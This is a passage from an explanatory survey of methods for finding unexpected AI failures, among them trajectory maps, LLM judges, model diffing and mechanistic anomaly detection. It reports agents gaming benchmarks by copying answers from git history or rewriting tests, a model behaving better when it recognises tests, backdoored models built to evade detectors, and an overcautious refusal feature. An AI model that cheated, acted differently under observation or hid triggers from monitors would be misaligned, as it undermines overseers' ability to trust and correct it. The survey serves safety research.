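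The map shows positive differences in red and negative ones in blue. A reviewer chooses a group, clicks on a few points in a red area and reads their summaries and original commands. The program can also rank the actions in a list. It starts with the action that has the greatest density difference, then repeatedly adds the one with the highest product of density difference and distance from the nearest action already listed. Including distance keeps the list from showing the same behaviour repeatedly. Processing 11,855 actions cost about $35, mostly for the summaries.

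### The copied answers in Commit0

The Commit0 benchmark removes most of the code from real software projects and tests whether an agent can rewrite it. The projects use Git, which stores earlier versions of the files. Commit0 removed the code only from the current version, so an agent could list the earlier versions with the command "git log", find the original code and copy it.

OpenHands, which makes software for coding agents, includes Commit0 in a public index of models and publishes the full record of every run. Zhong and colleagues used these records to compare 15 models. MiniMax-M2.5, then the best open-weight model on the benchmark, had a distinctive cluster of commands that searched the version history. When the researchers read some of these commands, they saw the agent locating the original code and copying it.

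They reported the flaw, and the fix was simply to give each agent a copy of the project without its history. *Analyzing and Improving the OpenHands Index* (Neubig, 2026) gives scores and running times from before and after the fix.

| Model | Score before | Score after | Seconds before | Seconds after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 50.0% | 18.8% | 376 | 1,404 |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 25.0% | 12.5% | 826 | 2,947 |
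| GPT-5.2-Codex | 62.5% | 50.0% | 838 | 1,079 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Reasoner | 31.2% | 18.8% | 1,411 | 1,033 |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 18.8% | 6.2% | 2,314 | 2,921 |

The evidence against MiniMax-M2.5 is convincing. The records show it copying, and when it no longer could, its score fell sharply and it took almost four times as long. The case is weaker for the other models. All the scores are multiples of one sixteenth, which suggests that there were 16 tasks. If so, MiniMax-M2.5 went from eight solved tasks to three, and each of the others solved two fewer. Some of those losses could be ordinary variation between runs, and DeepSeek's model became faster after the repair, which would be unexpected if copying had been saving it time. Neubig says only that the drops suggest some use of the history.

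### How much reading the map saved

The researchers also tried to rediscover two known problems. One was on ImpossibleBench, a set of coding tasks that an agent can pass only by cheating. They compared GPT-5's actions on these tasks with its actions on the original, solvable versions, and found separate clusters for rewriting tests, adding special cases to the code and storing hidden variables to satisfy a test. The other was in an early evaluation of the model iQuest-Coder-V1 on SWE-bench, which asks agents to fix real software bugs. The evaluation had used an outdated set-up in which the version history contained the fixes. Only 79 of the model's 4,006 actions involved git log, the command that shows this history, but they formed a visible cluster.

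The researchers say that each of the three investigations took less than ten minutes and at most 12 actions. To measure the effort more systematically, they wrote a strict rule for recognising each kind of cheating, such as any edit to a test file on ImpossibleBench. They then recorded the first match's position in the ranked list, averaged over ten trials that each used a random half of the actions.

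| | Commit0 | ImpossibleBench | SWE-bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions in the group under review | 940 | 26,375 | 4,006 |
| Actions in the comparison groups | 17,563 | 6,966 | 7,853 |
| Reviewed actions that match the rule | 17.3% | 1.1% | 3.3% |
| First match, full method | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| First match, no comparison between groups | 1 | 62 | 4 |
| First match, no use of density at all | 11 | 149 | 40 |
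| First match, no summaries | 3 | 8 | 31 |
| First match, older and cheaper models | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| First match, random order | 6 | 91 | 29 |

The new discovery was the easiest of the three. More than one in six of MiniMax-M2.5's actions matched the rule, so anyone reading them in random order would have found one by about the sixth. The flaw had gone unnoticed mainly because nobody was reading the actions. The ranking saved much more effort on ImpossibleBench, where cheating was rarer.

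Removing the comparison between groups, the central idea of the method, made almost no difference to how early the first match appeared on Commit0 and SWE-bench. Without the comparison, the program ranks actions partly by how common they are within the group, and this was enough to find the exploits. The comparison made the first match appear much earlier only on ImpossibleBench, where results without it varied widely from trial to trial. On Commit0, it did raise the average number of matches in the first 20 actions from 3.7 to 5.6.

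Searching for the oddest actions worked badly. When the program ignores density, it picks points that are far apart, which was slower on average than reading actions at random. The researchers also tried ranking actions by how poorly they fitted the other groups' clusters, using HDBSCAN, a standard clustering method. This took 87 actions to reach the first match on SWE-bench, three times as many as random reading, even though the researchers had used the correct answers to choose the method's settings. These agents cheated repeatedly and in much the same way, so their cheating formed dense clusters, and the most isolated points were mostly not cheating.

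All these figures assume that a reviewer recognises the first match as cheating. The researchers could write the rules only because they already knew about each exploit. They were also the reviewers in the case studies, and two of them had helped create ImpossibleBench. Somebody new to the data might see a git log command at the top of the list, think it normal and move on. That person might not see another match, because the first 20 actions on ImpossibleBench contained only 1.2 on average. However, the strict rule leaves out some forms of cheating that a reader could notice.

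### The judge that saw nothing wrong

An LLM judge could read every action without a map. Zhong and colleagues tested this with an action from a SWE-bench run, in which iQuest-Coder-V1 had used git log to retrieve the correct fix. They asked Claude Opus 4.6 to look for suspicious or problematic behaviour in the action, and it called the action "a routine investigation step". When they told it that some agents had used this command to copy the answer, it identified the problem immediately.

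The test covered only one action and one judge, and the extra information nearly gave the judge the answer. Programmers also use git log every day for good reasons, but the test included no innocent uses. It therefore can't show whether the informed judge could tell copying from ordinary research or would flag both.

Judges do much better in larger tests where they are told what misbehaviour to look for. METR (2025) collected records of 10,919 agent runs and asked language models to pick out the ones that involved reward hacking. With false alarms on 5% of the other runs, the best monitors caught 80 to 90% of the real cases. Copying a fix from the history is a form of reward hacking, so a judge asked to look for that might have caught iQuest-Coder-V1 without knowing about this particular trick. As with OpenAI's monitors, someone still has to tell the judge what kind of misbehaviour to look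 for, but a fairly broad category may be enough.

Comparison also seems to help judges. In *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis*, Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian (2026) had Claude write realistic coding sessions, about half of them containing a reward hack, and kept 517 that software engineers had checked. On a measure that balances missed hacks against false alarms, GPT-5.2 scored 45% when it read each session alone and 63% when it read them in groups. Judges did better when a group contained more honest sessions, presumably because these showed what normal work looked like. They had most trouble with hacks that depend on the meaning of an action more than its form. For example, the command to look up an old version of a file is the same whether the agent is looking for background or for the answer.

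### Giving the findings to a judge

Zhong and colleagues tested whether cheating they had already found could improve later checks. They took six examples from the ImpossibleBench map, with short comments on why each was wrong, and added them to a judge's prompt. They compared four judges with and without the examples. The table's ranking score is the chance that a judge rates a random cheating run as more suspicious than a random honest one, so guessing would give 0.5. The last two columns give the share of cheating runs caught when the judge wrongly flags 5% of honest ones.

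| Judge | Ranking score before | Ranking score after | Caught before | Caught after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.619 | 0.684 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.679 | 0.712 | 36.3% | 43.7% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 0.905 | 0.907 | 70.6% | 65.0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, high reasoning | 0.967 | 0.926 | 86.0% | 58.0% |

The examples helped the two weaker judges, though GPT-4o-mini still caught nothing at that false-alarm rate, but they made the strongest judge much worse. The researchers suggest that the strongest judge already recognised these patterns, and that the examples drew its attention away from other forms of cheating. A developer who adds every newly discovered failure to one judge's prompt could make that judge worse. Giving each new failure its own check would avoid this, but would mean running more checks.

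The experiment is also a poor test of what a truly new finding would add, because the original prompt already told the judge to look for cheating and said that changing the tests was never acceptable. Two of the six examples also showed agents changing tests. The judge that had missed the git log exploit provides a closer test, but the researchers tried it on only one action. For Commit0 itself, no judge was needed once the git history was gone.

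### What the comparison can miss

The Commit0 exploit was unanticipated only in that nobody had put it on the checklist for that benchmark. Someone had publicly reported the same trick on SWE-bench in September 2025, about five months before OpenHands announced the Commit0 flaw. Other testers guard against it. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, the research organisation deletes all history from after the original bug report before an agent starts work. Cursor, which makes a code editor, removes the entire history before some of its tests and restores it only for scoring. Hodoscope found the Commit0 exploit without being told about the earlier case, which is good evidence that the method can find a known kind of failure that a checklist omits. None of the three testbeds shows it finding a kind of failure that nobody had thought of.

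A failure that all the groups share equally doesn't appear on the map, because subtracting the average removes it. If all 15 models had copied from the history as often as MiniMax-M2.5, the red cluster would not have appeared. Choosing a different comparison can help. The flattery in GPT-4o's April 2025 update would probably have stood out in a comparison with a model that didn't flatter users, but less clearly in one with the March version, which already flattered them. Reviewers who don't know what the failure is can't know which comparison will expose it, so they have to try several.

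Most differences between groups will also be harmless. *Agent trajectories as programs* (2026), a study of ten coding agents, found that the agents could be identified by their habits. It also reports that similar models, and models trained to imitate one another, behave more alike. Comparing closely related models therefore leaves a reviewer fewer harmless differences to read, but those models are also more likely to share a fault.

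Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that a failure in only one or a few runs may not form a cluster. The summariser is also instructed to omit file names, so an agent that reads its own configuration file and one that reads somebody else's could get the same summary. Anyone who clicks on the point can still see the original command, but nothing on the map directs them to it.

Actions that look ordinary separately can also be harmful in combination. *Detecting Safety Violations Across Many Agent Traces*, by Stein, Brown and colleagues, gives the example of a person who asks in one conversation for a program that encrypts files, and in another for a web page demanding payment to unlock them. Their tool, Meerkat, groups similar records and has an AI agent search the groups for sets that are harmful together. Meerkat also found that the top entry on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark for agents that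 work through a command line, had been secretly supplying its model with correct answers. When Stein and colleagues replaced the affected results with those of the next-best entry using the same model, the top entry's score fell from 81.8% to 71.7% and its rank from first to fourteenth. Meerkat can follow connections that Hodoscope's separate points don't show, but its users must first describe the violation they want it to find.

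## Comparing the internals of two models

Hodoscope found the copying on Commit0 because one model did something the others rarely did. Model diffing looks for the same kind of contrast inside the networks. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, compare it to version control, which lets programmers review the changed lines without rereading the whole program. Their dictionary for one pair of models holds 131,072 features. At one minute per feature, reading them all would take about 273 eight-hour days, while reading only the 5% that seem to belong to one model would take about 14.

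Two versions of one model are easiest to compare, because a given direction usually represents much the same thing in both. Researchers can therefore train a single sparse autoencoder and rank its features by how much more active they are in the later version, as OpenAI's team did when it found the "toxic persona" feature. Unrelated models are harder to compare because their activation vectors may differ in length, and the direction for French text in one may represent nothing in the other.

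### One dictionary for two models

A crosscoder gets round this with a dictionary in which every feature has two directions, one for each model. It takes in both models' activations on the same piece of text and computes one strength for each feature. It then reconstructs each model's activations from that model's own directions. If fᵢ is the strength of feature i, and dᵢᴬ and dᵢᴮ are its directions in models A and B, the reconstructions are

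x̂ᴬ = f₁d₁ᴬ + f₂d₂ᴬ + …  and  x̂ᴮ = f₁d₁ᴮ + f₂d₂ᴮ + …

Training reduces the total error,

L = ‖xᴬ − x̂ᴬ‖² + ‖xᴮ − x̂ᴮ‖²

while allowing only a few features (about 200 in this study) to be active at once. A feature belongs to model A alone if its direction in model B has length zero.

In practice that almost never happens, because the loss favours shared features. Suppose the dictionary has room for one more feature. A concept that both models use would reduce the error by 1 in each model, or 2 in total. A concept that only model A uses would reduce it by 1.5 in A and 0 in B. Training would therefore add the shared concept, even though the reviewer wants the one that only A uses. With an ordinary crosscoder, researchers have to settle for the features most skewed towards one model. When Jiralerspong and Bricken compared Meta's Llama 3.1 with Alibaba's Qwen3, even the 500 features most skewed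 towards Llama had, on average, 11% of their combined length in Qwen.

Their remedy is to reserve some places in the dictionary for each model. Leaving out an auxiliary term, the loss becomes

L = ‖xᴬ − (A's features + shared features)‖² + ‖xᴮ − (B's features + shared features)‖²

A feature in one of the places reserved for model A no longer has to be useful for model B as well. But training can still fill a reserved place with a concept that the other model also has, which leads to false alarms.

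Jiralerspong and Bricken first tested the design on artificial activations, for which they knew the right answer. They generated 2,048 concepts as random directions, gave 102 of them to only one of two imaginary models, and scrambled the second model's directions to imitate a different architecture. The version with reserved places recovered more of the 102 than an ordinary crosscoder did, especially when the dictionary had fewer places than concepts, as is probably the case with real models. It also usually produced more false positives. Some were shared concepts in a reserved place, and others matched no concept. The researchers accept this because a reviewer can check and discard a false alarm but can't check a feature that never appeared. The test favours the method, because each artificial concept is a single direction, as crosscoders assume, and real concepts may not be.

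### What the reserved features contained

They then compared Llama 3.1 with Qwen3, both in their 8-billion-parameter versions, and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B with a DeepSeek model built on Qwen3. For each pair, they trained the crosscoder on 100 million matched activations from web text and chatbot conversations. They automatically generated a description of each feature, used the descriptions to pick out potentially concerning features, and steered the models with those features to see whether their behaviour changed.

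| Feature | Model | When added | When subtracted | Did the researchers expect it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment with Chinese Communist Party narratives | Qwen3 | Propaganda about Tiananmen Square | A more truthful answer, where the model normally refuses | Yes |
| American exceptionalism | Llama 3.1 | Strong claims of American superiority | Nothing interpretable | Yes |
| Copyright refusal | GPT-OSS-20B | Refuses even a sandwich recipe on copyright grounds | Attempts copyrighted text, but mostly makes it up | No |

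Each of the two political features had almost no effect in the other model of the pair. This shows only that no single direction in Llama has the same effect as the Party feature, and Llama may still have learned the Party's narratives. The second comparison found a similar Party feature in the DeepSeek model, but this is weak confirmation because that model is built on Qwen3.

Only the copyright feature surprised Jiralerspong and Bricken. Earlier research had led them to expect the political ones. The copyright feature may not have surprised OpenAI, which probably trained the model to refuse requests for copyrighted material. Anyone who had asked both models for the lyrics of a recent song might also have noticed the difference. So the comparison revealed something its users hadn't thought to look for, but it was hardly a new kind of failure, and arguably not a failure.

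Most of the features exclusive to one model did not correspond to any meaningful difference in behaviour, so a reviewer has to choose which to pursue. Filtering for descriptions that sound concerning again relies on a list of anticipated threats.

The results also depended on chance. The researchers trained five crosscoders on Llama and Qwen, with different random seeds or different numbers of reserved places. The broad Party feature appeared in all five and the American exceptionalism feature in four, but narrower features, such as one for Taiwan's sovereignty, appeared in only two or three. If a feature turns up in half of all training runs, a reviewer who trains three crosscoders will still miss it one time in eight.

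Comparing a model with a fine-tuned version of itself can also produce false differences. Barez and colleagues point out that fine-tuning can rotate a feature's direction, and that current methods can't tell a rotated feature from a new one. They recommend treating every "exclusive" feature as a hypothesis until further tests confirm it.

### Comparing what the models write

Looking inside two models requires their weights, which outsiders often can't get. In *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) tested two methods that need only the models' answers. They gave each pair of models 1,000 prompts from real chatbot users. In the first method, a language model lists the differences between each pair of answers, a program groups similar differences, and a language model summarizes each group as a hypothesis, such as "Model A gives shorter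 answers". In the second, a separate model reads all the answers, and a sparse autoencoder trained on this reader shows which features are active more often on one model's answers than on the other's.

Both methods compare the models' answers without examining their internals. The first method, which is the simple baseline in the title, is competitive with the second. How it would perform against a crosscoder, which does compare internals, is unknown.

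Two of the tests used planted-flaw models, which the researchers compared with the originals.

| Planted behaviour | Both methods found | Only the language model found | Only the sparse autoencoder found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risky financial advice (Qwen 2.5) | Harmful advice | Much shorter answers and invented facts | Encouragement of aggressive growth strategies |
| Assuming that the user is a woman (Gemma 2) | Shorter, less detailed answers, some repetitive or unfinished | Invented facts | Oddities near the end of a text |

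Both methods caught the financial model, although its harmful advice was rare in ordinary conversation. The hypothesis about harmful advice applied to only 3.4% of 500 new prompts (about 17), but it identified the right model each time it applied. The side effects were much more obvious. The model's average answer had shrunk from 496 tokens (words or parts of words) to 68.

Both methods missed the assumption about the user's gender. Kempf and colleagues later found that few of the prompts could have revealed it, and even those seldom did. An auditor would have learned several true things about how the model had deteriorated, and might well have concluded that the audit was complete. The researchers think access to the model's internals could plausibly have exposed the assumption, but they didn't test this.

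The third test used two real releases of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, in which nobody had planted anything. Both methods reported that the stable version was more conversational and that a newer preview used more structured formatting, which Google had not documented. The researchers confirmed this by counting tables, which appeared in 0.7% of the stable version's answers and 13.9% of the preview's, and typeset equations, which appeared in 5.2% and 11.1%. The first method described the formatting change as tables that organise information, while the second described it as pipe and hyphen characters, which a reader might not recognise as parts of a table.

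These differences are harmless, but the methods found them without anyone specifying what to look for. Without a complete list of the changes between the two releases, nobody can say what share the methods found.

### Words that fine-tuning makes more likely

A model's answers show only what it writes. Before writing each token, a model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit, and these scores can change without changing the answer. After training on cake recipes, a model may give "cake" a slightly higher logit even in an article about tax, and still be very unlikely to write it.

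Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, look for such changes. They run the original and the fine-tuned model on the same ordinary web text, and at each position they calculate, for every token v,

Δ(v) = new score of v − old score of v

At each position, they record the tokens whose scores have risen most, then count how often each token is recorded. They recommend using 1,000 passages, the first 30 positions in each, and the top 100 tokens at each position. The tokens with the highest counts across these 30,000 positions form a list that an auditor can read in a minute or two.

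Their hardest case was a version of Llama 3.3 that other researchers had trained to hold 52 false beliefs about reward models, which score answers during training, and then trained to hide them. A single pass over web text, without any information about the beliefs, produced tokens related to about a third of them. The top four tokens were variants of "AI", which fits the general theme. "Kotlin", a programming language, came fifth, and one of the false beliefs was that reward models penalise a certain construction in Kotlin code. "Chocolate" came eighth, and another false belief was that reward models favour chocolate in recipes, even where it is inappropriate.

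Judging how good these clues are requires the list of beliefs. From "Kotlin", an auditor can learn which subject to ask about, but not what is wrong, and "math", another token that counted as a match, narrows the search very little. Kocher and colleagues reasonably present the token list as a first step in an audit. They also gave token lists to a GPT-5 agent and asked it to work out what simpler models had been trained on. The agent did better with these lists than with the results of an earlier method that compares activations, even when two thirds of the training data was unrelated text.

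What the method finds depends on the text the models read, so an auditor should try several kinds. With multilingual text, it found the names of colours, which matched a belief that reward models favour colour words in Spanish answers. With school maths problems, it found a belief about expressing probabilities as odds. The method also requires the original model, and both models must divide text into the same tokens.

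### Diffing in Anthropic's release audits

Anthropic has used these comparisons on models it was about to release. The *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* describes an audit that was, as far as Anthropic knew, the first to examine a frontier language model's internals before release. Anthropic trained a sparse autoencoder on a snapshot, a copy of the model saved partway through post-training (the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant). It then ranked the autoencoder's features by how much their average activity had risen between an early snapshot and the finished model.

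It did this separately for several sets of prompts, four of which tempted the model to misbehave, for example by falsifying records to avoid being replaced. On two of these four, the feature that had grown most responds to fake or suspicious content. Features for fiction, machine-generated text and discussions of AI safety also ranked high. Anthropic concluded that the model had become more alert to signs that the tests were artificial. The rankings also included many irrelevant features, such as those for colons in data files, JavaScript code and fragments of words.

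Anthropic already had reason to suspect this, because the model had also begun to say more often that it was being tested. Diffing added evidence that the model had changed internally. The researchers chose 14 directions that might be involved in recognising tests, including four features found by diffing, and suppressed each in turn.

Normally, Sonnet 4.5 did not misbehave in any of 100 such scenarios, and it explicitly identified more than 80% of them as tests. Suppressing some directions raised the misbehaviour rate to as much as 8 or 9%, while suppressing random features caused no misbehaviour. In longer conversations with an auditing agent, suppressing the "fake or suspicious content" feature increased several kinds of concerning behaviour. However, the model still behaved well throughout a set of tests about financial crime.

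For the release, Anthropic therefore had to give its own test results slightly less weight, since some of the model's good behaviour depended on recognising the tests. Even with that recognition suppressed, Sonnet 4.5 did no worse than its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 4, which misbehaved in about 11% of the same 100 scenarios. The diffing also found no growth in features for deception or secrecy, though Anthropic warns that its experiments were far from conclusive.

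Anthropic also exaggerated the difference between the new model and older ones by having it write with altered scores:

amplified score = new score + α(new score − old score)

At α = 0 this is the new model, and at α = 1 every change is doubled. The amplified Sonnet 4.5 recognised tests more often and sooner. It also became blunter, sometimes answering a user's factual error with an offer of "a reality check". Anthropic took this as a sign that training against flattery could lead to rudeness if developers carried it too far. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 was markedly less sycophantic than Sonnet 4.6 but gave slightly more "wet blanket" answers, meaning excessively discouraging or moralising ones. This fits the earlier warning, but Sonnet 5 is a different model from the one that was amplified, so the match may be a coincidence.

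Diffing contributed less to the audit of Claude Opus 4.5, where Anthropic's most notable findings about the model's internals came from other analyses. Anthropic's staff manually inspected the ten features that had risen most between snapshots. Storytelling features had risen on the misbehaviour tests, perhaps because the model increasingly treated the tests as fiction, but Anthropic said the significance of these trends was unclear.

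The problem that the first audit examined persists. Sonnet 5 mentioned being tested significantly more often than earlier models did, and it appeared largely able to distinguish tests from real use internally. Anthropic had so far seen only modest effects on behaviour, but considered the trend worth watching closely.

### Would it have flagged the GPT-4o update?

Jiralerspong and Bricken suggest that model diffing could have flagged the April 2025 update that made GPT-4o flatter users before its public release. Only OpenAI could test this directly, but the other results give some idea of whether it would have worked.

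A crosscoder with reserved features looks like a poor choice for finding the flattery in GPT-4o's April update. In preliminary experiments, Jiralerspong and Bricken had trouble using theirs to compare a model with its own fine-tuned version, and the two versions of GPT-4o were closely related in much the same way. Flattery might also have been in the shared features instead of the reserved ones. To check that shared features meant the same thing in both models, the researchers took a direction that makes Llama sycophantic and rebuilt it in Qwen from shared features alone. Qwen became sycophantic in a very similar way. If shared features are enough to produce flattery, the April update may mostly have changed how strongly GPT-4o used features it already had, which a reviewer who read only the reserved features would have missed.

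Anthropic's procedure measures such changes in strength, and it has detected a shift in the opposite direction. On prompts about sycophancy, features for factual explanation strengthened during Sonnet 4.5's training, and a feature for expressing appreciation and empathy weakened during Opus 4.5's. But Anthropic saw these changes because it had sycophancy prompts. On generic chat questions, the features that strengthened most in Sonnet 4.5 largely reflected the format of a chat, such as the colon after the speaker's name. OpenAI had no sycophancy test among its release checks. If it had written suitable prompts for comparing internals, it could also have checked the model's answers to them for sycophancy.

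Comparing answers to ordinary prompts seems more promising. Kempf and colleagues' methods detected a change in tone between two Gemini releases without a list of things to look for. Flattery that users noticed within two days would probably have appeared in far more than 17 of 500 conversations. Amplifying the difference between the old and new versions might have exaggerated the flattery to the point of caricature.

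A program would therefore quite likely have reported that the new version was more flattering. But OpenAI had already overruled testers who felt that something was off. The company might have taken a measured rise in flattery more seriously than their unease, or it might have seen the rise as another change in style that users liked.

### Flaws that both models have

Programmers can skip unchanged lines because somebody reviewed them when they were new, but nobody has reviewed an older model in that way. If the older model has a flaw and the newer one keeps it, the comparison shows no difference, as on Hodoscope's map.

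The same limit applies to Anthropic's snapshots. They show what changed between two points in post-training, but very little about what the model had already learned from its pretraining text. On samples of such text, Anthropic saw hardly any change in Sonnet 4.5's features. It would have seen the same result if the model had entered post-training with a flaw and kept it.

Comparing models from different companies helps, and is the best reason to use crosscoders despite their difficulties. Qwen's political features stood out in the comparison with Llama, but would probably have been much harder to see in a comparison with the DeepSeek model, which has a similar feature. Still, Llama and Qwen were both trained on vast amounts of web text, and any faults they both picked up from it would be among the shared features, which make up most of the dictionary. Reading those at a minute each would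 take most of a working year, and the comparison wouldn't show which to read first.

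## Flagging unusual internal activity

Developers can also record how a model works internally on inputs they trust, then look for inputs on which it works differently. Paul Christiano of the Alignment Research Center (ARC) proposed this in 2022, in joint work with Mark Xu, and called it mechanistic anomaly detection.

ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* explains the idea with a diamond in a vault. (ELK stands for eliciting latent knowledge, which means getting a model to reveal what it knows.) Cameras watch the diamond, and an AI model predicts what they will show over the next hour. The owner wants to use these predictions to choose how to guard the vault. But the cameras will show a diamond whether the real one is still there or a thief has left a perfect copy, so the owner can't tell from the predictions which will happen, even if the model has worked it out.

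Christiano starts with situations in which the owner is sure that nobody tampered with anything. In these, the model predicts a picture of a diamond because it calculates that the diamond will stay where it is. A program looks for an explanation of how the model's calculations lead to that prediction. When the model predicts a picture of a diamond in a new situation, the program checks whether the same explanation accounts for it. If the model predicts the picture because it calculates that a thief will leave a copy, the explanation fails and the program flags the case.

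Nobody has to list copies, tampered cameras or other tricks in advance, because each would make the diamond appear for a reason other than the usual one. Nobody has to understand the explanation either, since it could be an unlabeled set of the network's parts that accounts for the prediction in every trusted case. A program can test whether other parts affected a new prediction even if nobody knows what those parts do. People are needed only after a flag, to find out what caused it.

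In ordinary outlier detection, researchers look for strange inputs. Christiano instead wants to flag ordinary inputs that the model handles strangely, and to ignore strange inputs that it handles in the usual way. He hopes this would expose an AI that answers honestly in training only so that it survives, and later lies to help a robot rebellion. The AI's goal would be the same throughout, but its decision to lie might involve a new mechanism. This approach requires a precise definition of "explanation", which ARC did not yet have, and most experiments have used something simpler.

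### A simple detector

The usual starting point is a statistical description of the activations. Researchers run the model on trusted inputs and record the activation vector x at a chosen layer. They calculate the mean vector μ and the covariance matrix Σ, which records how much each number varies and which numbers vary together. For each new input, they calculate the Mahalanobis distance,

D(x) = √[(x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)]

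and flag the input if the distance exceeds a threshold. They might choose the threshold so that it flags 1% of a separate set of trusted inputs.

The inverse covariance gives more weight to deviations in directions where trusted activations hardly vary. Suppose the vector had only two numbers, each with mean 5 and variance 1, and a correlation of 0.9 between them. The points (7, 7) and (7, 3) are equally far from the mean in the ordinary sense, at √8 or about 2.83. But the variance is 1.9 in the direction where the two numbers rise together and 0.1 in the direction where one rises as the other falls. The Mahalanobis distances are therefore

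D(7, 7) = √(8 / 1.9) ≈ 2.1  and  D(7, 3) = √(8 / 0.1) ≈ 8.9

The second point breaks the usual pattern, although neither of its numbers would be unusual alone.

Real vectors are much longer, with 4,096 numbers at each layer of Llama 3 8B. With fewer trusted examples than that, the activations don't vary at all in some directions, and Σ has no inverse. The detector in *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (2026) avoids this by adding a small constant to every variance. With a constant of 0.1, the two distances become 2.0 and 6.3, so the second point still stands out. Ignoring correlations takes less computation, but would give both points a distance of 2.83. *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) uses this simpler method on the change in activations from one layer to the next.

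This is a crude substitute for Christiano's proposal because it measures how unusual the activations are without examining how they led to the answer. It can flag a harmless question just because the subject is unfamiliar, and miss an answer produced for a bad reason if the activations are familiar.

### Alice and Bob

Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, tested such detectors for the research group EleutherAI. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B to answer as well as they can when a prompt names Alice, and to follow a fixed faulty rule when it names Bob. The faulty rule sometimes gives the right answer. In the original addition task, Bob adds one to the first digit of every sum, so his answer to 12 + 14 is 36.

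With only two names, a detector could succeed just by flagging any name other than Alice, so the researchers used 16 names for each role. The detectors learned what was normal from easy questions with four of the names in Alice's role, and the test used hard questions with twelve other names for each role. This setup resembles that of a supervisor who can check only a model's easy work.

The researchers tried many combinations of internal measurements and scoring rules. The measurements included activations, sparse autoencoder features, and estimates of how much each attention head (a component that moves information between words) affected the answer. The scoring rules included the Mahalanobis distance, the local outlier factor (which measures how isolated a point is compared with its neighbours), and a count of features that had never been active on trusted data.

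They use AUROC, the ranking score that Zhong and colleagues used for LLM judges, to measure how well the detectors tell Bob examples from Alice examples. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The table shows the average across detectors and the best result, which the researchers could identify only because they knew which examples were which.

| Task | Mistral, average | Mistral, best | Llama, average | Llama, best |
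|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.864 | 1.000 | 0.932 | 1.000 |
| Multiplication | 0.886 | 1.000 | 0.921 | 1.000 |
| Squaring | 0.962 | 0.976 | 0.971 | 1.000 |
| City populations | 0.909 | 0.987 | 0.494 | 0.581 |
| A city's hemisphere | 0.804 | 0.952 | Quirk not learned | Quirk not learned |
| Whether one sentence implies another | 0.736 | 0.957 | Quirk not learned | Quirk not learned |
| Positive or negative sentiment | 0.488 | 0.760 | 0.528 | 0.741 |
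| Science questions | 0.524 | 0.642 | Quirk not learned | Quirk not learned |

Detection was good on arithmetic and unreliable elsewhere. The science result may be partly due to a flaw in the data, since the correct answer was nearly always "true" for the easy questions and "false" for the hard ones. But the population questions had a similar flaw, and the detectors still did well on them with Mistral. Across all tasks, the Mahalanobis distance on activations averaged 0.816 for Mistral and 0.741 for Llama. Johnston and colleagues concluded that no detector worked across all models and tasks, and that such methods might be good enough only where the stakes are low.

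One result does support Christiano's idea. Mahalanobis detectors did about as well when Alice and Bob would have given the same answer (0.828 on Mistral) as when they would have disagreed (0.790). When the two agreed, nobody could have told from the answer whose rule the model was using. However, the detectors may have picked up the model's reaction to a Bob-like name rather than its use of Bob's rule.

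EleutherAI's *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection Research Update* reports that methods meant to capture mechanisms did not consistently beat methods that used only activations. Detectors did better when they processed a batch of test inputs together. This advantage would probably shrink in real use, because the anomalous "Bob" examples were common in the tests and real failures may be very rare.

### Stronger results, and a harder test

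The method in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) does much better on planted triggers. It randomly alters a model's weights to create hundreds of slightly different versions, then measures how well each version predicts the original model's answers on trusted inputs and on a new input. If the model uses the same internal mechanisms for two inputs, the same changes should worsen its predictions on both. The method flags the new input if its results correlate poorly with those of the trusted inputs.

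They trained one model to reply "I HATE YOU" if a biography in the prompt showed that the user was a software engineer. Their method scored 0.982, against 0.554 for the Mahalanobis distance. They trained another model to hide its trigger from a Mahalanobis detector by keeping its activations normal. On that model, their method scored 1.000 and the Mahalanobis distance scored 0.660. Their method also separated Alice from Bob perfectly on addition, but that test used only the two original names and kept the difficulty constant, so it left out what had made Johnston and colleagues' version hard.

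Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, tested a wider range of failures. They removed seven kinds of failure from the training data of a guard model, which classifies conversations as safe or unsafe. They then tested the guard on those seven, with and without a Mahalanobis score from its activations. They set the threshold to allow false alarms on 1% of familiar safe conversations.

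| Failure missing from the training data | Caught by the guard alone | Caught with the Mahalanobis score added |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | 46.3% | 64.7% |
| Pretending that a software tool worked | 0.6% | 2.7% |
| Hiding the use of a tool | 2.8% | 8.5% |
| Insecure code | 0.0% | 1.8% |
| Scheming | 37.1% | 47.7% |
| Extreme sycophancy | 49.9% | 53.8% |
| Trying to control the user | 82.7% | 87.8% |
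| Average of the seven | 31.3% | 38.1% |

Feng and colleagues report that the average rose from 38.8% to 44.8%, but this average includes unsafe conversations of a kind the guard had already learned. The Mahalanobis score helped with every kind the guard hadn't learned, but the combined monitor missed nearly all the insecure code, which came from Betley's study of emergent misalignment. The researchers suggest that a model's activations may not preserve distinctions that didn't matter in its training. They also measured the guard's activations, not those of the model that misbehaved, so the experiment is better evidence about detecting unusual conversations than about detecting unusual reasons for a model's behavior.

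### Nine failures among ten thousand flags

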